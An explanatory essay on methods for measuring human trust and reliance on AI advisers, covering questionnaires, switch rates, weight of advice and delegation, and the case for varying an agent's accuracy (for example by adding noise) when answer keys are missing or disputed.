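# Manipulating an AI agent's trustworthiness to measure human trust, and the problem of missing ground truth

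## What is measured when someone's trust in an AI adviser is measured?

An AI adviser is a computer system that gives a person an answer or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Radiologists get such advice about scans, loan officers get it about credit applications, and chatbot users get it on almost any topic. Because the adviser is sometimes wrong, a person who always follows it will adopt its mistakes, but ignoring it entirely would mean losing its correct answers. Since the 1980s, psychologists and engineers, and later computer scientists, have run experiments to find out how much people trust automated advice and whether they trust it the right amount.

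It is difficult to measure whether people trust an adviser the right amount. To show that they trust it too much, an experimenter has to know how good the adviser is, and the most informative experiments also require the correct answer to every question the adviser faces. Experimenters therefore often build advisers whose error rate they control, or pick questions where they know whether the advice is right. Outside the laboratory, the correct answer may not be known for years, experts may disagree about it, or nobody may have it.

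A more basic problem is that experimenters use "trust" to refer to at least five different measures, and these don't always rise and fall together.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. Roger Mayer and two colleagues (1995) defined it as the willingness to be vulnerable to what another person does, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues adapted this definition to machines in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They say a person trusts an AI model when the person believes it will keep to some contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The contract is whatever the person counts on the model for, written down or not. It could be fairness or privacy, but in advice experiments it is nearly always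 correct answers.

Vulnerability is essential to this definition. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who uses credit scores from an AI model. The officer stands to lose if an applicant defaults, and knows that the score could be wrong. If either condition is missing, there is no trust to measure, so they dismiss experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

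Trust is a person's attitude toward an agent. Trustworthiness is how well the agent does what people rely on it to do, which here mostly means how often its advice is correct. People can trust a bad agent or distrust a good one. They can also trust a good agent for a bad reason, such as a polished interface, so researchers call trust warranted only when the agent's trustworthiness causes it.

Reliance, unlike either of these, is the act of following the advice or leaving the task to the agent. Trust makes reliance more likely, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed little trust in AI, citing hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics,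 but still relied on it heavily, partly because turning to a human expert meant overcoming social barriers.

Researchers measure trust in two main ways. Perceived trust is what a person reports, usually on a questionnaire, and demonstrated trust is what a person shows by choosing to rely on the agent when something is at stake. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered 65 papers from 2012 to 2022. About 40% measured perceived trust, about 26% measured demonstrated trust and about 20% measured both. The rest ran no study with users.

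### One participant, three questions

Most experiments on demonstrated trust use the judge-advisor system, which psychologists first developed to study human advice. The participant is the judge, who answers a question alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how appropriately people rely on AI, and 20 of them used this two-stage design. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also uses it, with a confidence rating before and after the advice.

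*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) gives a clear example. Its 72 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw profiles from 1994 census data. Each profile listed eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's. In half of the conditions, they saw the AI's prediction before choosing. They received a base payment of $3, gained five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

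That bonus was what participants had at stake. Getting all 40 questions right rather than all wrong was worth $2.80, which made them only slightly vulnerable. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that small bonuses like this create enough risk to test trust, but warns against applying the results to high-stakes decisions. That seems about right, since relying on an algorithm for a five-cent question is weak evidence of what someone would do when the question is about a biopsy.

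Now take an invented participant, Ines, who does three questions of this sort.

| Question | Ines's first answer | The agent's advice | Ines's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above $50,000 | above $50,000 | above $50,000 |
| 2 | below $50,000 | above $50,000 | above $50,000 |
| 3 | above $50,000 | below $50,000 | above $50,000 |

How much does Ines trust the agent? It depends on which number the experimenter takes.

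### Five ways to put a number on it

An experimenter can measure a person's trust by asking her about it. Many trust questionnaires derive from one that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, which has twelve items about qualities such as deceit, reliability and integrity. According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues tested the twelve-item scale on current AI applications in 2025 and produced a three-item version. Scores on both versions shifted when researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and scores on the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system.

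However, people may not act on the intentions they report. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a different trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with participants' tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so they account for only about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. Questionnaire scores also use different units from the agent's accuracy. If Ines averages 5 out of 7 and the agent is right 75% of the time, there is no known way to convert between the two scales and tell whether 5 is too high. In favour of questionnaires, Mehrotra and colleagues note that they capture trust as a nuanced belief, whereas reliance can have causes other than trust.

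The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the agent's advice. Ines's rate is two out of three, because she matched it on questions 1 and 2. But she had already reached the same answer alone on question 1, so she may have ignored the advice there. Such coincidental agreement can be common. Zhang's participants were right 65% of the time by themselves, and the AI was right 75% of the time. With only two possible answers, a person and a model with those accuracies would agree on about 58% of questions without communicating, if their mistakes were independent. The participants and the AI probably agreed more often than that, because Zhang and colleagues found that people tended to struggle on the same cases as the AI.

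The switch rate deals with this by leaving out questions where the user and the system agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the number of decisions where the user switched to agree with the system, divided by the number where they initially disagreed. Ines disagreed with the agent twice and switched once, so her switch rate is one half. Zhang and colleagues call this the stricter measure of trust because it counts only deliberate changes of mind.

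Keeping only the trials with initial disagreement leaves less data to analyse. *Why not both?* (2023) found that under this restriction its statistical tests lost much of their power and no longer detected significant differences. The switch rate also misses any effect the advice had on the discarded questions. Hearing the agent repeat her answer on question 1 may have made Ines surer of it, but according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), reliance cannot be inferred where the first answer and the advice already match. A switch may also reflect how little Ines trusts herself. If her first answer was a guess, she could give it up without much trust in the agent.

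Where the answer is a quantity, experimenters can record how far the person moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose question 2 had asked for the income in dollars. Ines guesses $40,000, the agent's figure is $60,000, and she settles on $55,000. She has moved $15,000 of the $20,000 between her guess and the agent's figure, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it fully. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) says that judge-advisor studies typically report a mean weight of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own judgement.

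A participant who ignores the advice on 70% of questions and adopts it completely on the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3, the same as someone who moves 30% of the way towards the advice every time. Earlier work cited by Love and colleagues found such a mixture, with weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. But in their own experiment, in which 89 people judged proportions of coloured dots, plain averaging was the most common strategy.

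The fraction also becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the denominator shrinks towards zero, and researchers have to decide which cases to exclude. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter. The weight of advice was 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert when small gaps between the first estimate and the advice were excluded, and the ratios were limited to between 0 and 1 and averaged person by person. A pooled estimate from the same rounds, which gave large gaps more weight, produced 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, moving the company's AI from last place to first. The confidence intervals around the pooled figures were wide and overlapping, so there is little reason to believe either ranking.

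Advice can affect a person even when its weight is zero. Schultze and colleagues (2015) found that advice close to a person's own estimate could leave the estimate unchanged and still raise the person's confidence in it.

The fifth measure is delegation, in which the person decides whether to leave a question to the agent before seeing its answer. Miller describes a version called the trust fall, named after the exercise in which people fall backwards into a colleague's arms. Participants first watch or use a machine, then choose between relying on its answers and solving the problems themselves. Delegation fits Mayer's definition best of the five measures, because Ines cannot read the advice first and reject it if it seems silly.

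Hiding the advice also prevents Ines from using her own knowledge to catch a bad answer, which matters in practice. Her decision to delegate reflects her opinion of the agent in general, or of its chances on this kind of question, but not how she would treat a particular piece of advice. It also depends on how good she thinks she is at the task. If she believes the agent is right 90% of the time and she is right 95% of the time, she keeps every question for herself, and her delegation rate of zero looks like distrust.

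Zhang and colleagues showed the AI's prediction to only half of their participants and found no significant difference between the two groups in how often people went with the AI. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because the rate for participants who saw the prediction covered only the questions on which they and the AI disagreed, while the rate for the others covered every question.

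All the behavioural measures assume that advice comes in separate pieces, each with a clear before and after. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with chatbots often don't fit this assumption. A user may accept one argument from a reply, reject its conclusion, ask a follow-up question and reach a view that neither party held at the start. Researchers have no agreed way to decide whether that counts as a switch.

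### No correct answer needed

The table of Ines's answers omits what the three people in the profiles really earned, and none of the calculations needed it. Three above-or-below questions have eight possible sets of correct answers, and under all eight Ines's agreement rate is two thirds and her switch rate is one half. Keeping her own answer on question 3 was a mistake if the agent was right every time, but it gave Ines her only correct answer if the agent was wrong every time.

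In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) showed 177 people photographs of faces and asked them to estimate each person's age and, on a scale from 0 to 100, how trustworthy the face looked. Only the age estimate has a correct answer. The advice was the average rating from earlier participants, but people were not told its source, so the experiment did not test trust in AI. The weight of advice could be calculated with the same formula for both estimates, and was 0.54 for age and 0.39 for trustworthiness.

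Agreement and switch rates can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, because their formulas require only answers distinct enough to compare. Ibrahim and colleagues write that these measures presume a known ground truth, which is mistaken if taken literally. But people want to use the rates to judge whether reliance was appropriate, and that does require the correct answers. A switch rate of 80% may be sensible with an excellent agent and reckless with a poor one. Raees and Papangelis make the same complaint about the two rates, each of which appeared in eight of their 22 studies. Some measures do score each act of reliance as right or wrong, but their names can mislead. Mehrotra and colleagues use "agreement percentage" for a measure that counts agreement only when the AI was correct, while Zhang's measure of the same name counts all agreement.

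### Ground truth and the answer key

Scoring right and wrong requires a standard, and the literature often uses "ground truth" for two different ones. Ground truth means the answers that are in fact correct, while an answer key is the list of answers that the experimenter marks against. The two are the same for sums, unless the key contains a typing error, but they can differ for other tasks. Miller remarks that the ground truth in such studies is often missing or "not really 'ground' at all".

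The income experiment shows a mild form of this difference. Zhang and colleagues call the incomes recorded in the census data the ground truth, but strictly those records are an answer key. The ground truth is what each person earned that year, and the record matches it only if the person reported the figure correctly and nobody introduced an error afterwards. If a man who earned $55,000 reported $45,000, an agent that predicts "above $50,000" for him is right, but the researchers would score it as wrong.

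## Why must the experimenter vary how trustworthy the agent is?

Suppose the census records are accurate, and the agent that advises Ines is right on 75% of the income questions. Ines expects it to be right about 75% of the time, so her trust matches its accuracy, but this could be luck. She may have based her estimate on the tidy layout of the screen, in which case she would have expected 75% even from an agent that was right half the time.

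A user's trust is warranted only if the agent's accuracy causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by asking whether the user's trust would change if the agent's accuracy did. A correlation between trust and accuracy doesn't show that one causes the other. A company with a large budget can often afford both a polished interface and a good model, so trust and accuracy could rise together across products even if users ignored accuracy. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, trust that came from the interface would not change.

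They derive a three-step protocol from this test:

1. Measure people's trust in the agent.
2. Change how trustworthy the agent really is, by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more a person's trust changes when the agent's trustworthiness changes, the more of that trust was warranted. A large change is good evidence of warranted trust, provided that trust stays the same in a comparison group whose agent doesn't change. A lack of change is harder to interpret. If Ines sees no sign between the two measurements that the agent has got worse, her trust won't change, whatever it was based on.

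### Miller's requirements

Miller, who co-wrote that paper, turned the argument into requirements for studies of explanations and other methods that help people understand a model. Participants must do a task with a measurable outcome. They must also face some risk and know that they lose something by trusting the agent too much or too little. If the study is about demonstrated trust, they need a real choice about whether to rely on the agent. Finally, the experimenter must vary the agent's trustworthiness between levels that are known or at least estimated, and measure trust at each level.

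Risk is fairly common in user studies, at least in a mild form. Mehrotra and colleagues found some element of it in 78% of the studies they reviewed. Participants won or lost points in 46% of the studies, and their pay depended on performance in 22%. Only one study used a dangerous task, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling.

Experimenters must vary the agent's trustworthiness because comparing trust with and without an explanation doesn't show whether the explanation helped. Suppose researchers show an explanation to half of their participants, and average trust is 4 out of 7 without it and 5 with it. The explanation helped if people would otherwise have trusted the agent too little, but it made things worse if they would already have trusted it too much.

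Suppose the researchers test two explanations, A and B, each with a good agent and a poor one. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Trust in the good agent (right 90% of the time) | Trust in the poor agent (right 60% of the time) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Explanation A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Explanation B | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Both explanations raise trust in the good agent from 4 to 5, so a study with only that agent would show no difference between them. But A also raises trust in the poor agent by 1, so it makes people more trusting without helping them see which agent deserves it. B lowers trust in the poor agent by 1, so it does help them. Researchers can measure this with the interaction, which is the change in trust for the good agent minus the change for the poor one. It is 1 − 1 = 0 for A and 1 − (−1) = 2 for B.

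Much of the research on explanations concerns the simpler question of whether they raise trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey by Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), describes the evidence as mixed and inconclusive. One reason they discuss is that an explanation can expose faults that users would otherwise have missed, so a fall in trust can mean that the explanation worked. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 90 studies on whether explainability increases trust, but even a clear yes from that many studies would not show whether the agents deserved the added trust.

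The same caution applies to averages from studies that do use two agents. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made loan decisions with two AI systems, and average trust rose from 2.98 without an explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. That rise could have come from an explanation like A or one like B. The study's comparison of novices and experts is more informative. Novices responded most to whether there was an explanation at all, while experts' trust matched the quality of both systems.

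### An experiment that varied both

An early experiment of the kind Miller wants appeared three years before the 2022 paper. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to imagine running a company's social media and to mark tweets as offensive or not. They recruited 327 people and kept 286 after attention checks. Each person classified 15 tweets alone, then classified the same 15 with a classifier's prediction on the screen. Participants were told only that the second set was "very similar".

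The researchers built three classifiers, which were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of test tweets. They made the worst one by training the best design on reversed labels. They also varied the explanation. Some participants saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced the verdict, others saw highlights on four words picked at random, and the rest saw no highlights. Each participant was in one of the nine resulting conditions. The table gives each condition's average score on a 19-item trust questionnaire.

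| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than explanation did. No classifier was trusted more than a more accurate one, whatever explanation came with it. Highlighting the influential words didn't raise trust in any of the three classifiers, and it narrowed the gap in trust between the best and worst from 1.0 to 0.8. On this measure, the explanation made trust track accuracy slightly less closely, but a difference of 0.2 between rounded averages is weak evidence.

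The behavioural results show the opposite pattern. Papenmeier and colleagues measured how often participants abandoned a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so. With the 97% accurate classifier, the share was 0.36 for people who saw the influential words and 0.06 for people who saw no explanation. So the people who reported the most trust were the least willing to adopt the classifier's mistakes. However, a classifier this accurate gives each participant only one such opportunity in 15 tweets. With about 32 people per condition, these shares represent roughly a dozen people and two people. The researchers call this measure ambiguous and say it needs validation.

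The 3% classifier is also an odd choice for a poor agent. With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, and anyone who noticed the pattern could have reached 97% by always choosing the opposite answer. Participants rated this classifier less predictable than the best one, although the two were equally predictable. The experiment shows that people notice when an agent is almost always wrong. The drop from 97% to 76% is a more realistic test, and without explanations it lowered reported trust only from 3.0 to 2.6.

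### The right direction and the right amount

Many researchers who study whether trust is appropriate vary the agent's trustworthiness. Among the self-report studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, the most common approach was to vary the system's reliability and check whether trust ratings changed with it. One team used systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% reliable, and another lowered reliability from 100% to 67%, 50% and finally 0%. The review only covered papers about appropriate trust, though, so this practice is probably less common in trust research in general.

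Other researchers in the review compared people's ratings with the reliability of a single, unchanging system, even though the two are on different scales.

Their review distinguishes absolute trustworthiness, which is how good the agent is, from relative trustworthiness, which is whether it is better or worse than another version or than it used to be. Relative trustworthiness is easier to work with, because the researcher only has to check that trust rises when the agent improves and falls when it gets worse. But trust can change in the right direction and still be far too low.

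For example, suppose Ines gets 65% of questions right on her own and can't tell which ones she is likely to get wrong. She delegates 20% of the questions to an agent that is right 95% of the time. When the experimenter replaces that agent with a perfect one, she delegates 25%. Her trust has moved in the right direction, and by Jacovi's protocol some of it is warranted. Yet her overall accuracy only rises from 71% to about 74%. If she had delegated every question, she would have reached 95% with the first agent and 100% with the second.

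To see that Ines delegates too little, the experimenter needs actual figures for the agent's accuracy and for hers. Some studies in the review used such figures to calculate the ideal number of tasks to delegate, then measured how far participants were from it. Questionnaire scores have no such ideal, so even explanation B in the invented table may leave people with too little trust in the good agent.

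### Can a field study do without manipulation?

Miller argues that these methods cannot work in field studies where researchers can't manipulate trustworthiness, because without manipulation "we are not truly measuring trust". The quoted remark goes too far, because a hospital can survey its nurses to learn how much they trust a system. But it can't learn from the survey whether their trust depends on how good the system is.

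The claim about explanations is more convincing, but it needs a correction, because an agent's reliability sometimes varies by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied such an accident at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States. Staff there decide which calls to send for investigation, and from August 2016 a computer tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases. A technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros, which made some of the scores wrong. The researchers later compared the scores that staff had seen with the scores the tool should have shown. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest.

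Nobody could ethically have run this as an experiment, and the staff had far more at stake than a five-cent bonus. The case is good evidence that they did not follow the scores blindly, but weaker evidence about trust. Staff could still see the correct records, so they may have acted on a family's history without forming any opinion of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that staff had to consider things the score didn't cover, so someone could trust it and still override it with good reason. The corrected score is also only what the tool would have predicted, which may differ from what happened to the child.

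The tool gave no explanations, so the study can't show what effect they would have had. The researchers suggest that explanations might have helped staff spot the fault or discouraged them from checking the original records. To find out, the researchers would have needed the same fault in a place where some staff saw explanations and others didn't. So Miller is right that a study of explanations needs agents, or versions of an agent, that differ in reliability. But the researcher doesn't have to cause the difference, as long as they know where the difference is and can rule out other reasons for the change in behaviour.

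Observational studies can still answer other questions. In Allegheny County, the share of calls that staff sent for investigation stayed at about 45% after they began using the tool, but rose from 58% to 71% among the calls the tool rated most serious. This shows that the tool influenced people's choices, but not whether it improved them. Interviews can reveal what people think an agent is good at and why they stopped using it.

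Questionnaires can also register large differences between agents. For *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot or a self-driving car, then gave them the twelve-item questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. A chatbot that answered simple questions correctly averaged 4.57 out of 7 for trust, and one that claimed 50 is bigger than 5,000 averaged 2.00. Separate scores for trust and distrust also fitted the answers better than a single score. This could help distinguish people who suspect an agent from people who don't know enough about it to trust it, although Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the split may partly come from mixing positively and negatively worded items. Their participants only watched videos and had nothing to lose, so the scores measure perceived trust at most.

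### Four uses of an answer key

Experimenters use an answer key for four purposes, which need different amounts of information at different times.

| Purpose | Questions that need an answer | When the experimenter needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agent's reliability | enough to estimate its accuracy | before the experiment |
| Scoring reliance as right or wrong | every question scored | any time, even years later |
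| Giving participants feedback | every question with feedback | as soon as they have answered |
| Paying participants for accuracy | every question that counts towards the bonus | before payment |

Papenmeier and colleagues used their answer key to choose sets of tweets on which the classifiers were as accurate as in testing, and again to score whether people moved towards the truth. In Allegheny County, the researchers could use the corrected scores only for scoring, because the corrected scores didn't exist until the researchers calculated them. Setting reliability depends least on a key, since an experimenter who only needs one agent to be worse than another can add noise to the worse agent's answers. Experimenters can also pay participants without a key.

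Feedback and pay affect what participants know and what they are trying to do, so they affect how the experimenter should interpret a mistake. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast and then sees no rain. Taking it may still have been the best decision, given the forecast and how bad it would have been to get wet. Likewise, a person who follows an agent that is right 95% of the time will sometimes follow it into an error nobody could have foreseen. Hullman and colleagues argue that experimenters can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best choice, including how the experimenter would score them. Of the 39 studies they examined that claimed to have found flaws in people's decisions with AI, only 10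 gave participants that information in at least one condition.

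## Can a whole agent be made better or worse without knowing the right answers?

Miller suggests turning a good agent into a poor one by adding noise, which means replacing some of its answers at random. Researchers can also swap in a weaker agent. Both are agent-level manipulations, because they change how reliable the whole agent is. Other designs keep the same agent and pick questions that it gets right or wrong. Miller points out that picking questions this way requires ground truth, and suggests noise as the easier option. An experimenter can replace an answer at random without knowing whether it was right.

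Whether that is enough depends on what participants have to choose between.

### Two agents, or an agent and oneself

In the within-subject design that Miller describes, every participant uses both versions. Ines does some practice questions with agent A and some with agent B, without being told that B's answers contain noise. Then, in the test, she picks A or B to answer each new question, without seeing either agent's answer or any explanation first. The experimenter counts how often she picks A. If a type of explanation helps people recognise the better agent, participants who saw it during practice should pick A more often than participants who didn't.

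Meeting both agents creates order effects. If Ines starts with A, B's mistakes may seem worse by comparison, and if she starts with B, she may still be suspicious when A takes over. Researchers therefore counterbalance the order, so half the participants meet A first and half meet B first. This stops order effects from favouring one agent on average, although each participant still experiences them.

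In the between-subject design, each participant meets only one agent, then chooses between the agent and herself on every question, as in the trust fall. This rules out order effects between agents. But some people are more trusting or better at the task than others, and those differences make the groups harder to compare, so the experimenter needs more participants. Miller also sees a small advantage in letting people meet both agents, because researchers can then ask them how the two differed.

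A large difference in reliability can produce a clear difference in trust even when each person sees only one version. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, about 190 people each used either a high-reliability or a low-reliability aid. Average trust was 3.14 for the better aid and 2.30 for the worse one, a gap of more than one standard deviation. The researchers also varied the aid's transparency. Greater transparency sped up correct decisions and reduced workload, but it had no detectable effect on trust in either aid, so it didn't help people tell the good aid from the poor one.

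Other experiments have found no such difference in reported trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people identify colours with an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but trust did not differ between the groups throughout the experiment. A researcher who measured only trust might have concluded that people hadn't noticed the change.

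The two designs also require different knowledge of the agents. When Ines chooses between A and B, she should always pick the better agent, however small its lead, unless she can tell which questions suit which agent. So the experimenter only has to know which agent is better. When she chooses between an agent and herself, the experimenter needs accuracy figures for both. If Ines is right 65% of the time alone and noise lowers an agent's accuracy from 90% to 66%, she should still delegate, but not if noise lowers it to 60%.

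An experimenter without an answer key is therefore better off having Ines choose between two agents, though she has to pick one even if she trusts neither. Picking A shows that she trusts it more than B, but she might still prefer to answer every question herself.

### A drone swarm and three Pacman players

*Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) combined the two designs. Its 32 participants supervised a swarm of drones that looked for targets and recommended whether to collect each one. According to Miller, each person worked with swarms of differing reliability, in counterbalanced order, and chose whether to rely on the swarm or their own judgement. The researchers lowered reliability by adding noise, and gave participants trust questionnaires at intervals.

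Hussein and colleagues had trust ratings and behaviour from the same people at different levels of reliability, so they could use mediation analysis to estimate how much of reliability's effect on reliance passes through trust. They found that trust carried a significant part of the effect; earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on this. Their evidence is weaker than that of an ordinary experiment because they controlled reliability but not trust. Someone who spots several bad recommendations might give the swarm a low rating and also stop following it, even if low trust wasn't why they stopped.

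Higher reliability raised the rate of correct acceptances and lowered the rate of correct rejections. One plausible reason is that people who expect good recommendations check them less carefully. This can be reasonable, because a supervisor who catches a smaller share of a better swarm's bad recommendations may still accept fewer of them. Suppose a poor swarm makes 40 bad recommendations in 100 and its supervisor rejects half of them, so 20 get through. If a better swarm makes 10 bad ones in 100 and its supervisor rejects only two, eight get through.

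Scoring acceptances and rejections as correct requires an answer key, so the experiment that Miller cites to show how easy noise is had one.

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) is Miller's example of the within-subject design, and it used no noise. The researchers trained three agents to play Pacman, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while escaping ghosts. They rewarded one agent for its score and another only for eating power pills, the pellets that let Pacman eat ghosts. They rewarded the third for its score but deducted extra points when a ghost caught it. A game has its own measure of success, so the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of play by each agent and used its average score as the ground truth. They hid the score from participants.

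The 133 participants watched video summaries of the agents and, for each of the three possible pairs, chose which agent should play on their behalf. Each correct answer earned ten cents. Some people saw scenes picked at random, and others saw scenes picked by an algorithm that favoured moments when the agent's best move had a much higher estimated value than its second-best. Among people who saw no other explanation, those with the random scenes chose correctly 1.63 times out of three on average, and those with the selected scenes 2.1 times. Guessing would have averaged 1.5, so people may have learned almost nothing from the random scenes about which agent was better. Highlighting the parts of the screen that influenced the agent's move brought no significant improvement.

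Researchers can also weaken an agent by training it less. Huber and colleagues describe an earlier study by Amir and Amir that did this with three Pacman agents, and people had the most trouble with the two whose performance was closest. Researchers can also plant a flaw. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used a Breakout agent that depended on "hint pixels", small green dots on the screen. After watching it play, 67.7% of participants thought it was following the ball. When they watched again with the influential parts of the screen highlighted, the same percentage said it was attending to the dots. The researchers could be confident that this agent's strategy was less robust than the normal agent's because they had created the weakness themselves.

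Weaker agents have one clear advantage over noisy ones, because their mistakes come from what they learned and not from added noise. But less training doesn't guarantee worse answers to the particular questions in an experiment, so the researcher has to check, which requires correct answers or a score. Which agent is better can also depend on what the user wants. A Pacman agent that always avoids ghosts might survive longest but score the fewest points. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) repeated the choice between Pacman agents and asked people which one they would want for particular goals.

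### How much worse is the noisy agent?

The effect of noise on the agent's accuracy can be calculated. Suppose each question has K options, exactly one of which is right, and the agent answers a share a of the questions correctly. The experimenter picks a share p of the agent's answers at random and replaces each with one of the other K − 1 options, also at random.

Replacing answers that were right makes them wrong, which costs the agent pa of its accuracy. Replacing answers that were wrong sometimes helps, because one in K − 1 of the replacements happens to be right. That returns p(1 − a)/(K − 1). Subtracting the gain from the loss gives the overall effect:

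fall in accuracy = pa − p(1 − a)/(K − 1) = p(aK − 1)/(K − 1)

With two options, this is p(2a − 1). The table shows what happens when the experimenter reverses 30% of an agent's answers to yes-or-no questions.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | −30 |
| 90% | 66% | −24 |
| 75% | 60% | −15 |
| 60% | 54% | −6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 46% | +6 |

Noise makes an agent worse when aK is greater than 1, that is, when the agent beats random guessing. Experimenters can usually assume this of a serious adviser, even without an answer key. But if an agent does worse than random guessing, noise improves it. The worst of the three tweet classifiers built by Papenmeier and colleagues was right 3% of the time, and this amount of noise would raise its accuracy to about 31%.

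Miller is right that noise can produce a better agent and a worse one without ground truth, but the experimenter won't know how far apart they are. The same noise lowers one agent's score by 24 points and another's by 6, and an experimenter without an answer key doesn't know which of these agents she has. This falls short of Miller's own requirement that the levels of trustworthiness be known or at least estimated.

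Suppose participants see 20 answers from each version and trust the two equally. Whether this is a failure of judgement depends on how often the original agent was right. If it was right 90% of the time, participants saw about two mistakes from the original and seven from the altered version, and should probably have noticed the difference. If it was right 60% of the time, they saw about eight and nine, and trusting both equally was reasonable.

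The starting point also affects whether people should use the agent at all. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work finding that an automated aid may be worse than no aid once its reliability falls below about 70–75%. Noise that lowers an agent from 90% to 66% takes it below that threshold, while an agent that falls from 60% to 54% was already below it.

The drop in accuracy varies less between agents when questions have more options. With four options, replacing 30% of answers lowers a 90% agent to 64% and a 60% agent to 46%, drops of 26 and 14 points. A wrong answer that is replaced has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right, so corrected errors offset less of the loss.

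A small answer key solves most of the problem. If the experimenter marks 100 typical answers and 90 are right, the agent's accuracy is probably between about 84% and 96%. By the formula for yes-or-no questions, adding 30% noise then lowers it to between about 64% and 68%. The marked questions don't have to be the ones participants will see, but they must be of the same kind. If answers are available mainly for easy questions, which seems likely in many fields, the experimenter will overestimate the accuracy of both versions.

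### Pure guessing and rival answer keys

Chance is one level of accuracy that an experimenter can set without an answer key. If she replaces every answer with a random choice from all K options, each has a 1/K chance of being right, whichever option is correct. On average, the agent is then right on half of yes-or-no questions and a quarter of four-option questions. This holds whenever each question has one correct option, even if nobody knows which one it is.

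Chance accuracy, 1/K, is the only level that can be set exactly without knowing the right answers. Any method of answering a question with K options has some chance of being right under each possible correct answer. These K chances add up to 1, because the method always picks exactly one option, so they average 1/K. A method that does equally well whatever the correct answer is must therefore have a 1/K chance of being right.

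An experimenter can make an agent perform badly without knowing the right answers by having it guess at random. Participants who would beat chance on their own will lose accuracy, on average, by delegating to it, and the experimenter can know this without marking any answers. In a short test, luck still matters: an agent that guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions will usually get anywhere from 6 to 14 right. Hullman and colleagues would also insist that participants have only made a mistake if they had some way to find out that the agent was guessing. The comparison is also extreme, since people who learn to avoid a useless agent may still be unable to distinguish one that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time.

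If experts disagree about the answers, it can even be unclear which version of the agent is better. Suppose two panels of moderators label a set of tweets, and every tweet one panel calls offensive is acceptable to the other. An agent that matches the first panel on 90% of these tweets matches the second on 10%. After the experimenter reverses 30% of the agent's answers, it matches the first panel on 66% and the second on 34%. The change makes the agent worse by the first panel's answers but better by the second's, so if participants then trust it less, the panels would disagree about whether that reaction is sensible.

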